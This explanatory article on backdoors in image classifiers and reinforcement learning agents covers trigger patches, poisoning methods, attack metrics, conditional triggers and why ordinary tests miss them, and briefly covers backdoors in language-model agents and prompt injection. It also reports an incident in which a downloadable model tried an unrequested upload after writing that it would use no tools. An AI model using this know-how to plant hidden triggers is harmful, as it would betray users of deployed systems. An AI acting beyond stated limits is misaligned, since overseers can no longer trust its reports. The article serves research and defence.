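# Backdoors in image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents: how trigger patches and trigger words switch behaviour

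## What is a backdoor in a trained model?

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network with a backdoor to classify US road signs. It classified ordinary photographs about as well as a network trained without a backdoor, but when they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, it labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign.

That network had a backdoor, a hidden rule in a trained model that changes the model's behaviour when a certain signal is present. The signal, here the yellow note, is the trigger. The label the trigger should produce, here "speed limit", is the target class. For a model that chooses actions instead of labels, the equivalent is a target action. Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by poisoning, which means altering training data, labels or rewards so that the model learns something its user did not intend. Many researchers use "trojan" to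 mean the same thing as "backdoor".

Gu and colleagues show why such a rule is possible by describing two networks that receive the same picture. One classifies the sign, the other only detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user specifies the model's architecture, so the attacker has to train a single network to do both tasks.

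### How classifiers and agents produce an output

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, is 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds an offset and applies a non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes.

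The last layer produces one score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. Suppose a sign classifier gives a photograph the scores 2 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning". Softmax converts these to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "stop". If a pattern in the picture adds three points to the "speed limit" score, the probabilities become roughly 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02, and the label changes to "speed limit" even though the score for "stop" is still 2.

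During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the labels on many examples, measures the error with a loss function, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss does not depend on why a feature predicts a label. If all the training images that contain a small yellow square are labelled "speed limit", weights that connect the square with that label will reduce the loss, just as weights that connect an octagon with "stop" do.

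A reinforcement learning agent has no list of right answers. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or the state of a game, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network much like a classifier, except that its last layer scores the available actions. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward that the agent can expect over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

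r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1.

The agent tries actions, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that led to more reward than expected. After enough attempts, an agent that earns a point for reaching an exit and loses one for stepping into a pit will walk around the pit.

Reinforcement learning agents differ from classifiers in two ways that affect backdoors. First, an agent's action changes what it observes next, so one wrong action can have consequences long after the trigger has disappeared. Second, an agent generates its training data by acting, so an attacker can tamper with observations and rewards as they occur, without altering a stored dataset.

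### The patch formula

The simplest trigger for an image model is a patch of pixels. A short formula describes how it gets into a picture:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original image and x' is the image with the trigger. The mask m is 1 at each pixel where the patch replaces the original and 0 at every other pixel. Δ holds the new pixel values. The multiplication is pixel by pixel.

Suppose the trigger is a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner of a 28×28 image of a digit, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The mask is 1 at the square's nine pixels and 0 at the other 775, and Δ is 1 at those nine pixels. A corner pixel with brightness 0.1 becomes (1 − 1)·0.1 + 1·1 = 1. A pixel in the middle of the digit with brightness 0.6 becomes (1 − 0)·0.6 + 0·Δ = 0.6, whatever the value of Δ there. The patch covers just over 1% of the image. In a colour image, the same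 mask applies to the red, green and blue values.

The mask can also take values between 0 and 1. With m = 0.2, the dark corner pixel becomes 0.8·0.1 + 0.2·1 = 0.28, so the trigger is a faint overlay instead of a solid square. Some triggers that researchers have used, such as slight warps of the whole picture or natural features like a pair of glasses, do not fit the formula. To cover these, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general notation, T(x; τ), where T is any operation on the image and τ describes the trigger. The formula also describes an edited file, whereas a real sticker is photographed at varying sizes, angles and light levels, so its pixel values differ from one photograph to the next.

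### Two conditions, two measures

A backdoor has to meet two conditions. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally; with it, the model does what the planter chose.

Gu and colleagues express the first condition as an acceptance test. The user measures the delivered model's accuracy on held-back labelled images and accepts the model only if the accuracy reaches a threshold. The second condition compares the delivered model with an honestly trained one. On every input that contains the trigger, the backdoored model must give the output the planter wants, and that output must differ from the honestly trained model's. The definition covers targeted attacks, where the planter chooses in advance which wrong label the model gives, and untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do.

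Each condition has its own measure, which Abbasi and colleagues write as probabilities over a test set. With f for the model, y for an image's correct label and t for the target class:

clean accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = P[ f(x') = t ]

If a model labels 950 of 1,000 ordinary test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. If someone adds the trigger to 900 images from other classes and the model labels 882 of them as the target class, the attack success rate is 98%. Both figures are needed to judge a backdoor, because a broken model that labels every image as the target class, say "speed limit", has an attack success rate of 100% but is too inaccurate on ordinary images for anyone to use.

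The measured attack success rate depends on which test images are counted. A test set usually contains some images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, an accurate clean classifier, meaning one with no backdoor, would therefore show an attack success rate of about 10%, so experimenters often leave those images out. A patch may also lower a clean model's accuracy by obscuring part of the image. In one of the road-sign tests by Gu and colleagues, the clean network's average accuracy fell from 90% to 82% when the yellow square appeared. For untargeted attacks in particular, experimenters need to compare the backdoored model with a clean one on the same triggered images to see how much of the damage comes from the backdoor.

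For agents, the usual counterpart of clean accuracy is the reward the agent collects when no trigger is present. Success with the trigger is harder to define, because an attacker may want a single action, a long series of actions or just a low score.

### Why an ordinary test set cannot reveal it

Accuracy on a test set estimates how well the model will do on similar inputs. Test images normally come from the same collection as the training images and do not contain the trigger, so the hidden rule stays inactive throughout the test. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in a corner that they had checked was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor. The attacker does not need to know which images the user has held out for testing.

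Testing a model on more images without the trigger does not reveal a backdoor. The tester would have to include the trigger, and guessing it is impractical. A patch of nine greyscale pixels in a fixed position, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible patterns, and other patch sizes and positions add more. Practical search methods use the model's internal calculations instead of guessing.

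Cruder forms of poisoning are easier to notice than backdoors. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which an attacker could make the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time by poisoning 10% of the data. Testing on an ordinary validation set would reveal this attack because the model fails on ordinary images. A backdoored model fails only on inputs that the validation set doesn't contain.

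### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly to a human, so that an untampered model gets it wrong. An adversarial patch does the same with a visible pattern that an attacker can print and stick on an object. In both cases the attacker searches for a weakness the trained model already has. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses a pattern first, and training then makes the model respond to it. The pattern can therefore be as unremarkable as a Post-it note, whereas an adversarial patch has to use a pattern that fools the existing model.

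Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a cure for adversarial examples. They reasoned that neural networks are designed to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. A rule about yellow squares works mechanically like a rule about octagons. The argument seems sound, although it does not rule out defences aimed specifically at backdoors.

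Backdoors and adversarial patterns can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They note that a detector that finds a patch which flips a model's labels may have found either a planted trigger or an adversarial pattern. Some adversarial patterns work on many different images, much as planted triggers do. A model that keeps getting one class wrong may also be badly trained rather than poisoned. The TrojAI test team tried to build test models that were accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, so that planted triggers would stand out, but false alarms remained a major problem. Some attacks deliberately combine the two methods. Abbasi and colleagues describe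 one that needs both a poisoned model and a specially crafted disturbance of the input.

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text the model will process, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. One way to distinguish it from a backdoor is to give the same input to a clean copy of the model. If the bad behaviour persists, it comes from the input, and if it disappears, it comes from the tampered copy.

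The literature uses "backdoor" more loosely than this. Reese and colleagues apply the term to attacks that place malicious records in an agent's stored memory, attacks that hide instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants, and one attack that works entirely through examples in the prompt, without access to training data or weights. All of these can produce trigger-like behaviour, but if a backdoor is a rule inside the trained model, they are closer to prompt injection, and a defence that inspects weights would not detect them.

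### Points of entry

Training a large network is expensive, so users hand the work to an outside company or download a finished model and adapt it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues identified this as the main opportunity for an attacker. An outside trainer is in the strongest position to attack because it can add poisoned examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm or set weights by hand, as long as the returned model has the agreed architecture and passes the accuracy test.

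An attacker who can only poison data has less control, because another party runs the training in good faith. The attacker still has considerable opportunity, because developers assemble large datasets from the open web and cannot check every item. Reese and colleagues point out that parts of some public datasets are hosted on web domains that can expire and change owners, so the content may no longer be what the dataset's creators collected.

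Downloaded weights can carry a backdoor from their original training or from someone who edited them later. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* covered a demonstration by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos that changing a handful of neurons in a language model can be enough to hold a trigger. A user who has a trustworthy copy of the original weights can detect even tiny edits by comparing the two versions. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) name poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to get backdoors into coding agents.

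In reinforcement learning, an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training environment. Anyone who supplies the simulator, or controls its connection to the learner, can change what the agent observes and which actions earn a reward. Unless someone records the whole training run, there may be no dataset to examine afterwards.

Less common routes include malicious components in the model's architecture, harmful updates from participants in shared training, and memory faults induced by an attacker. The route matters for defence because screening a dataset won't detect a backdoor inserted by editing the weights. Buyers also often have no access to the training data. For both reasons, TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models.

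### Cases outside research

No planted backdoor of this kind appears to have been publicly documented outside research as of early December 2026. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". The TrojAI programme had also tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

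The incidents they do list are of other kinds. Attackers have uploaded model files that run ordinary malware. Others have tried to skew Gmail's spam filter through data poisoning, but without a trigger. An intern at ByteDance reportedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code.

The nearest candidate, in October 2026, involved Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. The Canadian AI company Cohere had asked it to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), a summary of Cohere's account, the model instead tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and rerunning the same prompt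 produced a normal detection rule. Cohere could not tell whether the cause was intent or a leftover from training. Alibaba had not commented by the next day, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

Check Point, a security company, then replayed the moment 64 times, as described in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with a rule that sends data to one fixed address. But Wes also points out that each replay began with the upload command already half written, so we can't tell from them how often the model starts such an upload or what prompts it to. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe action but not a proven backdoor, which seems right. The low frequency of the behaviour doesn't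 rule out a backdoor, because a rare trigger would also activate it rarely. A convincing case for a backdoor would need a signal that reliably switches the behaviour on and some evidence that a person put it there, and nobody has published either.

The lack of reported incidents is only modestly reassuring, because detectors miss backdoors, particularly in large language models, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would not have caused an incident.

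## How does a small patch make an image classifier give the wrong label?

Researchers have learned how backdoors work mostly by planting them and examining the results. For image classifiers, this began with the 2017 study by Gu and colleagues that produced the misread stop sign. A four-page version won the best attack paper award at a 2017 machine learning security workshop, according to NYU's *Best attack paper award at NIPS ML'Sec17*, and a longer version followed in 2019. Gu and colleagues experimented first with handwritten digits and then with road signs, and finally tested whether a backdoor survives when someone retrains the network for another country's signs.

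### Handwritten digits

For the digits, Gu and colleagues used a standard network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. A fully connected layer combines all the numbers it receives. Trained on clean data, this network labelled 99.5% of test digits correctly.

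The researchers tried two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image: a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. To plant the backdoor, they copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, and put the copies in the training set. They left the architecture unchanged, but in some runs they had to adjust training settings, such as the size of each weight update, to bring the error down.

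The original images stayed in the training set with their correct labels, so the network trained on the same handwritten digit twice, once labelled as a 1 and once, with a bright pixel in the corner, labelled as a 5. Only the pixel could account for the different labels.

The simplest version of the attack makes a network label triggered images of one digit as another digit. Gu and colleagues used the single-pixel trigger and trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairings of true digit and attacker's label. These networks mislabelled between 0.45% and 0.67% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.5% for the network without a backdoor. They gave triggered digits the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time, with the lowest rate coming from the network trained to label 1s as 5s.

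The backdoored networks thus responded to the trigger more reliably than they classified ordinary handwritten digits. People write digits in many ways, and some are hard for anyone to read, whereas the bright pixel always has the same position and brightness.

A second version, the all-to-all attack, makes the network label every triggered digit as one higher, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean images, compared with the honest network's 0.50% on clean images. The task is harder because the network has to recognise the digit as well as the pixel, so a badly written digit can cause a mistake with or without the trigger. That probably explains why the triggered error is close to the ordinary error and well above 0.09%. For 9s, the hardest digit for the honest network, the backdoored network's error was 0.99% both with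 and without the trigger.

Gu and colleagues note that this amounts to fitting three networks into one: a normal digit reader, a second reader with shifted labels, and a trigger detector that chooses between them. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalises the idea of "learning two classifiers in one" by defining a model family's memorisation capacity, roughly the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a model can memorise on top of the correct classifier. If that capacity is zero for the available triggers, a backdoor attack through poisoned data cannot succeed, so the digit network's capacity was evidently above zero.

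As the share of poisoned images in the training set rose, errors on triggered images fell and errors on clean images increased. The attack still worked at 10%, the smallest share that Gu and colleagues plotted for this experiment.

### Road signs

Road signs are a harder case for an attacker than digits in a fixed frame, because they appear at different distances, angles and light levels, and the classifier first has to find them. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that extracts features from a whole photograph, proposes regions that might contain an object and labels each region. They trained it on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, which they grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

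The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. Boxes in the dataset marking each sign's location let the researchers scale the trigger to the sign, but they had no information about the sign's angle. For each trigger, they trained one network to label stop signs with that trigger as speed-limit signs.

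| Network | All clean signs correct | Clean speed-limit signs correct | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three pictures worked, but less reliably than the digit triggers. This is probably because the photographs vary much more, which also makes clean accuracy lower.

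The backdoors reduced accuracy on clean images by different amounts depending on the trigger and the class. Gu and colleagues describe the drop as less than 1%, which is right for the yellow square and the flower, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points with the bomb. Every backdoored network also lost accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the target class, and the bomb network lost 12 points there. A user who checks only overall accuracy would miss this, while one who checks each class might notice a weak spot but would need an honestly trained network for comparison to know that it was unusual.

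They also trained networks to give any sign with a trigger a randomly chosen wrong label. When the trigger was the yellow square, the backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the square. A network trained without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of them correctly, so covering part of the sign explains only a little of the failure. On signs without the square, the backdoored network's accuracy was 86.4%. This backdoor reduced accuracy on clean signs more than the yellow-square backdoor in the stop-sign attack did.

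All of these test images had digitally added triggers. Gu and colleagues ran only one physical test, using the real stop sign with the Post-it note, and the network gave the wrong label with 95% confidence. This shows that a real note can activate a backdoor learned from digitally pasted squares. They tested only one photograph of one sign, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would work at other distances or in other weather.

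### Why training produces the rule

A few extra points on one score can change a label, and a second worked example shows why training adds them. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the networks above. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign gives a score of 6 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and ignore all other classes. Softmax gives "speed limit" a probability of

e² / (e⁶ + e²) = 7.4 / 410.8 ≈ 0.018

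Now suppose that one unit in the network responds to a yellow square and adds 8 to the "speed limit" score whenever the square is present. The scores become 6 and 10, and the probability becomes

e¹⁰ / (e⁶ + e¹⁰) = 22,026 / 22,430 ≈ 0.982

Any addition above 4 would have been enough to change the label.

Training builds such a connection because the connection reduces the loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the training label. For a poisoned image labelled "speed limit", this loss is about 4.02 without the extra 8 points and 0.018 with them.

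The size of the push from each image is also easy to work out. Let a be the output of the trigger-sensitive unit, 1 when the square is present and 0 when it is absent, and let w be the weight that connects it to the "speed limit" score. If p is the probability of "speed limit", and y is 1 when the training label is "speed limit" and 0 otherwise, then the slope of the loss with respect to w is

(p − y) · a

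At the start of training, the slope on a poisoned stop sign is (0.018 − 1) · 1 = −0.982. The negative sign means that a larger w lowers the loss, so training increases w. Once w reaches 8, the slope is only −0.018, and training barely increases w any further. On every image without the square, a is 0, so w has no effect on the label and the slope is exactly 0. These images therefore do not stop w from growing.

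The trigger is the only feature that predicts the altered labels without making the correct ones harder to predict. The network could also fit the false labels by weakening the link between octagons and "stop", but that would increase the loss on all the ordinary stop signs in the training set. In a real network, the trigger's effect is less isolated because its detector shares weights with everything else, and this may be one source of the small losses in clean accuracy.

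To produce the all-to-all result, the network needs units that respond to the trigger and the digit in combination. For example, a unit might respond to the bright pixel together with the shape of a 3, and raise the score for 4. Adding a fixed amount to one score cannot produce this result, because every triggered digit would then get the same label. The non-linear functions between layers allow units to respond to such combinations.

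If this account is right, networks should learn the trigger early and easily. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested this with nine kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned training images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the attacks, including the patch attack from the 2017 study, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two passes through the training data. Li and colleagues explain this much as one would explain the digit results: an ordinary dataset contains hard examples that take time to learn, whereas the attacker has added a direct link between one pattern and one label. The network also tended to learn the more successful attacks faster.

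*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) connects this speed with simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest features that predict the label, such as a colour or a texture, rather than more complex ones. A trigger is about as simple as a predictive feature can be. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) reports that networks can memorise a single predictive pattern for an entire class, and gives this as the reason poisoning a small part of the data is often enough to plant a backdoor.

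In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues give the most direct evidence that clean images are largely unaffected. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to one class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of red-square images varied between networks. Networks trained on more of these images gave the chosen label more strongly to other images with a red square. Their output on ordinary images did not change with that number, which is consistent with the zero slope in the example.

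Khaddaj and colleagues use this to define how strong a feature is. Let g(k) be the average output on images with the feature when k of the training images contain it. The strength is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Pictures of a rare dog breed have high strength in this sense, because a few more of them quickly improve accuracy on that breed, while another picture with grass in it changes little. Triggers behave like the rare breed, but the gain eventually runs out. In an experiment with 5% poisoned images, networks trained on half the data had already learned the rule so well that further examples made no difference. From this and other results, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is a feature like any other, and that it can't be identified as malicious from the data without assumptions about what the attacker did or what clean data look like. They propose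 assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature present. This assumption held in most of their experiments, although they had to measure strength on smaller subsets for the heavily poisoned set.

A mathematical treatment arrived in September 2026. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes:

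f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f gives the class. The first term is an ordinary weighted sum, c is a constant, and the squared term responds strongly to inputs that lie far along one direction, u. When the training data are clean, the best value of β is zero and the squared term vanishes. When some of the data carry a trigger and a false label, β becomes non-zero, and the squared term acts as a trigger detector that pushes triggered inputs towards the target class.

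A small amount of poisoning hardly changes clean accuracy in this model, because the neuron becomes slightly better on one clean class and slightly worse on the other, and the two changes approximately cancel. Seddik and Seddik also compare the neuron with a linear model that cannot form the squared feature. On data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, the same poisoning gave an attack success rate of 97% against the neuron and 15% against the linear model. The ability to learn useful features therefore also makes a network easier to backdoor.

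The model is greatly simplified. It assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the exact solution sets u to match the trigger in advance. When Seddik and Seddik let training find u instead, the result was reasonably close to the trigger, with an overlap between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. They found the same ordering in a larger neural network, which was easier to backdoor when its features could change during training than when they were effectively frozen.

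### What the trigger does inside a network

The unit that responds to a yellow square was made up for the example, but Gu and colleagues found something similar when they displayed the first-layer filters of their digit networks with the all-to-all backdoor. Both the single-pixel network and the pattern network had filters that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. This is plausible because the trigger is small and constant, and each filter covers a square of 5×5 pixels.

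The road-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the signs, and therefore the triggers, vary in size and angle. They suggest that these networks build up a trigger detector over several layers, as the networks do for other shapes. They compared average activity in the last convolutional layer on clean and triggered images and found three distinct groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

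Comparing averages shows that certain neurons respond to the trigger, but it does not prove that the wrong label depends on them. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested cause and effect in a newer type of network, the vision transformer. This network cuts an image into square pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between the tokens. An extra summary token collects the information the network needs to choose a label. In such networks, a feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' activity, and need not have neurons of its own.

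To find the direction for a backdoor, they ran pairs of images through the network, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the difference in activity at a given layer:

r = average of (activity with trigger − activity without trigger)

They then intervened in 33 backdoored networks. Adding r to the activity of all tokens for a clean image produced the target class 93.7% of the time on average. Subtracting r from triggered images restored the correct label in 53.8% of cases, up from 2.1%. Finally, they changed the weights so that no layer could write anything along r. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%.

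That is strong evidence that a single direction carries most of the backdoor in these networks. The main exception was a trigger blended into the whole picture, which the weight change did not remove on one dataset. Computing r requires knowing the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues present the method as a way to study backdoors, not as a defence. For a fixed patch, adding r to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but adding it to the summary token alone worked only in later layers, often with a sharp jump over two or three layers. This suggests that the network first detects the patch where it sits in the image and then passes the result to the part that decides the label.

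### Retraining on Swedish signs

Users who adapt a downloaded network often use transfer learning. They keep the convolutional layers, which detect general shapes, and retrain only the last layers for their own task. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would remain after this retraining. They kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored network for US traffic signs unchanged and trained its three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. For comparison, they did the same with a US network without a backdoor.

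On Swedish signs without the trigger, the network derived from a backdoored one was right 74.9% of the time and the network with no backdoor 72.7%, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked the first. With the trigger present, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6% and the second's to 70.2%. The table gives the change in accuracy for each class, in percentage points, when the trigger appears.

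| Swedish sign class | Change, honest network | Change, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.4 | −11.6 |
| Mandatory | −4.8 | −22.3 |
| Prohibitory | −4.3 | −8.3 |
| Warning | −17.3 | −22.6 |
| Other | −2.4 | −17.2 |

On average, the trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and 2.5 points in the clean one, so most of the drop comes from the backdoor. On warning signs, however, accuracy fell by 22.6 points in the backdoored network and 17.3 points in the clean one, so much of the drop there probably comes from the sticker covering part of the sign.

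The study's abstract reports a larger average drop of 25%, which comes from a strengthened variant of the attack. The network produced by that variant was also less accurate on clean signs than the one described here.

Gu and colleagues found that the neurons that responded to the trigger in the US network still did so in the Swedish one, as expected, because the user never changed the layers that contain them. The slope formula suggests why the effect became weaker and less specific. Clean Swedish signs leave those neurons inactive, so retraining barely adjusts the new weights leading out of them, and these stay near their random starting values. When a sticker appears, the neurons send a strong signal through these more or less arbitrary weights, which disturbs the scores without favouring a label the attacker chose.

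Keeping the convolutional layers fixed probably helped the backdoor survive. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that, for a similar patch on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning (further training from the existing weights) cut the attack success rate from 95.0% to 1.5%.

For the Swedish scenario to happen, someone has to download the backdoored network. In the 2019 version of the study, Gu and colleagues examined how easily an attacker could swap a file in two popular model libraries of the time. A user can normally check a download by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the published one. In the Caffe Model Zoo, 20 of the 27 models with description pages had no published hash. One well-known model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 user comments mentioned this. Keras, the other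 library, published hashes, but a bug stopped its download function from checking them. When the researchers replaced a stored hash with zeros, the model still loaded, and they reported the bug to the developers.

They recommended that model authors sign their files digitally, as software publishers do. A signature would prevent a third party from substituting another model, but it would not protect against an author who had planted the backdoor.

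## What else can act as a trigger for a vision model?

The training process that links a Post-it note with "speed limit" can link almost any other recognisable property of an image with a label, as long as the property predicts the label in the poisoned data. Researchers have used this to build triggers that look nothing like a sticker, such as faint patterns, changes of colour or shape, objects, and combinations of objects.

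### From faint overlays to everyday objects

A blended trigger is a picture laid faintly over the whole input image. In the patch formula, the mask m has the same small value at every pixel. With m = 0.1, no pixel changes by more than 0.1. The network can still detect the overlay because the changes follow the same pattern in every poisoned image, so a unit can add up weak evidence from thousands of pixels. According to Abbasi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proposed such triggers in 2017 to make backdoors less conspicuous. One of their overlays was a picture of Hello Kitty. Liu, Qiao and colleagues reused it at half strength in *DETOUR* (2026) to compare triggers.

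A colour filter over the whole image can also act as a trigger. The TrojAI programme used what Reese and colleagues call "instagram-triggers", such as a sepia tone. The network has to recognise the overall tint rather than match a pattern, so defences that look for a compact patch will not find one.

Warping shifts the contents of a picture slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and stretched. WaNet, a warping attack from 2021, takes a small grid of random shifts and enlarges it to the size of the image to set how far each part moves. The network has to recognise this particular distortion. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports that WaNet also trains the network on correctly labelled images with a noisy version of the warp. This presumably keeps the network from reacting to every bent line.

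Some triggers have no fixed appearance. In one family of attacks, a second network generates a different faint pattern for each image, and the classifier learns to recognise what these patterns have in common. Someone who recovered the pattern from one image could not use it to trigger the backdoor with another.

Semantic triggers are things that people would recognise and consider normal. In the best-known example, also from the 2017 work by Chen and colleagues, someone could get past a backdoored face recognition system by wearing a specific pair of sunglasses (described in Koffas, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, 2021). The network must respond only to that pair, or ordinary sunglasses wearers would set off the backdoor and expose it.

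The trigger can also be an everyday object that is already in the scene. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack in which a person holding an umbrella was labelled a "traffic light". An attacker would not have to add anything to such a scene, but would have little control over when the backdoor is activated.

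### Poisoned images with correct labels

In the attacks on digits and road signs, the poisoned images had false labels, so a person who checked the dataset could notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so someone who compares each picture with its label finds no mistake.

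An attacker has difficulty teaching a network the trigger with such images, because the network can usually recognise them without it. The slope for the trigger's weight is (p − y) · a. Suppose a speed-limit sign carries a yellow square and its correct label, and the network already gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.98 because it recognises the sign. The slope is then (0.98 − 1) · 1 = −0.02, and the weight hardly grows. If the sign were harder to recognise and the probability were only 0.3, the slope would be −0.7, which is 35 times as large.

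According to Abbasi and colleagues, Turner, Tsipras and Madry altered poisoned images in 2019 with adversarial perturbations or a generative model, while keeping the labels plausible to a human. The usual features then predict the label less well, so the trigger becomes easier to learn than those features. When the trigger later appears on a stop sign, it raises the score for "speed limit", just as it would after ordinary poisoning.

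A trigger can also make an object detector, which finds and labels several objects in one picture, miss objects. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts triggers in the background of training images, where the annotations correctly show no object. The detector learns to treat the trigger as background and later ignores objects that carry it. This seems to be less reliable than poisoning with false annotations. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger with the object, only 32% to 38% of objects went undetected, depending on the detector. Ma and colleagues report that randomly resizing each image twice is enough to defeat a similar attack.

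### Triggers that work only under certain conditions

To give detection methods a harder test, the TrojAI team built triggers with conditions attached. Its early images combined a street scene, a traffic sign and a coloured polygon that served as the trigger, placed either on the sign or in the background. Reese and colleagues distinguish global triggers, which send every class to one target class, from three conditional kinds:

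| Condition | When the trigger works |
|---|---|
| Class | Only on images from one chosen class |
| Position | Only in a certain place, such as the bottom left of the sign |
| Colour | Only in one colour, so that a red polygon works and others do not |

One model could contain up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. For instance, one polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 while another turned class 5 into class 1. Two triggers could also share a source class, with a red polygon turning class 2 into class 3 and a blue one turning it into class 4. The team could have added more triggers, but this risked unintended errors.

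Making a class-conditional trigger, which works only on images of a chosen class, takes more than poisoning images from that class. Suppose the patch should make the network label only stop signs as speed-limit signs. If the training set shows the patch only on stop signs, the network can fit all the poisoned images by learning that the patch means "speed limit", whatever sign it is on. It would then probably label a warning sign with the patch as a speed-limit sign too.

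The TrojAI team therefore also put the patch on other classes during training and kept their correct labels. For a warning sign with the patch, a is 1 and y is 0, so the slope for the weight from patch to "speed limit" is p. Because p is positive, training reduces the weight. A unit that responds to the patch alone increases the loss on these images, but a unit that responds only to the patch together with a stop sign does not. Correctly labelled examples of the patch in the wrong place or colour would teach the other conditions in the same way.

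These conditions make a backdoor harder to find by experiment. A tester who guessed the exact polygon but put it on a warning sign would still see the correct label.

### Missing boxes and extra boxes

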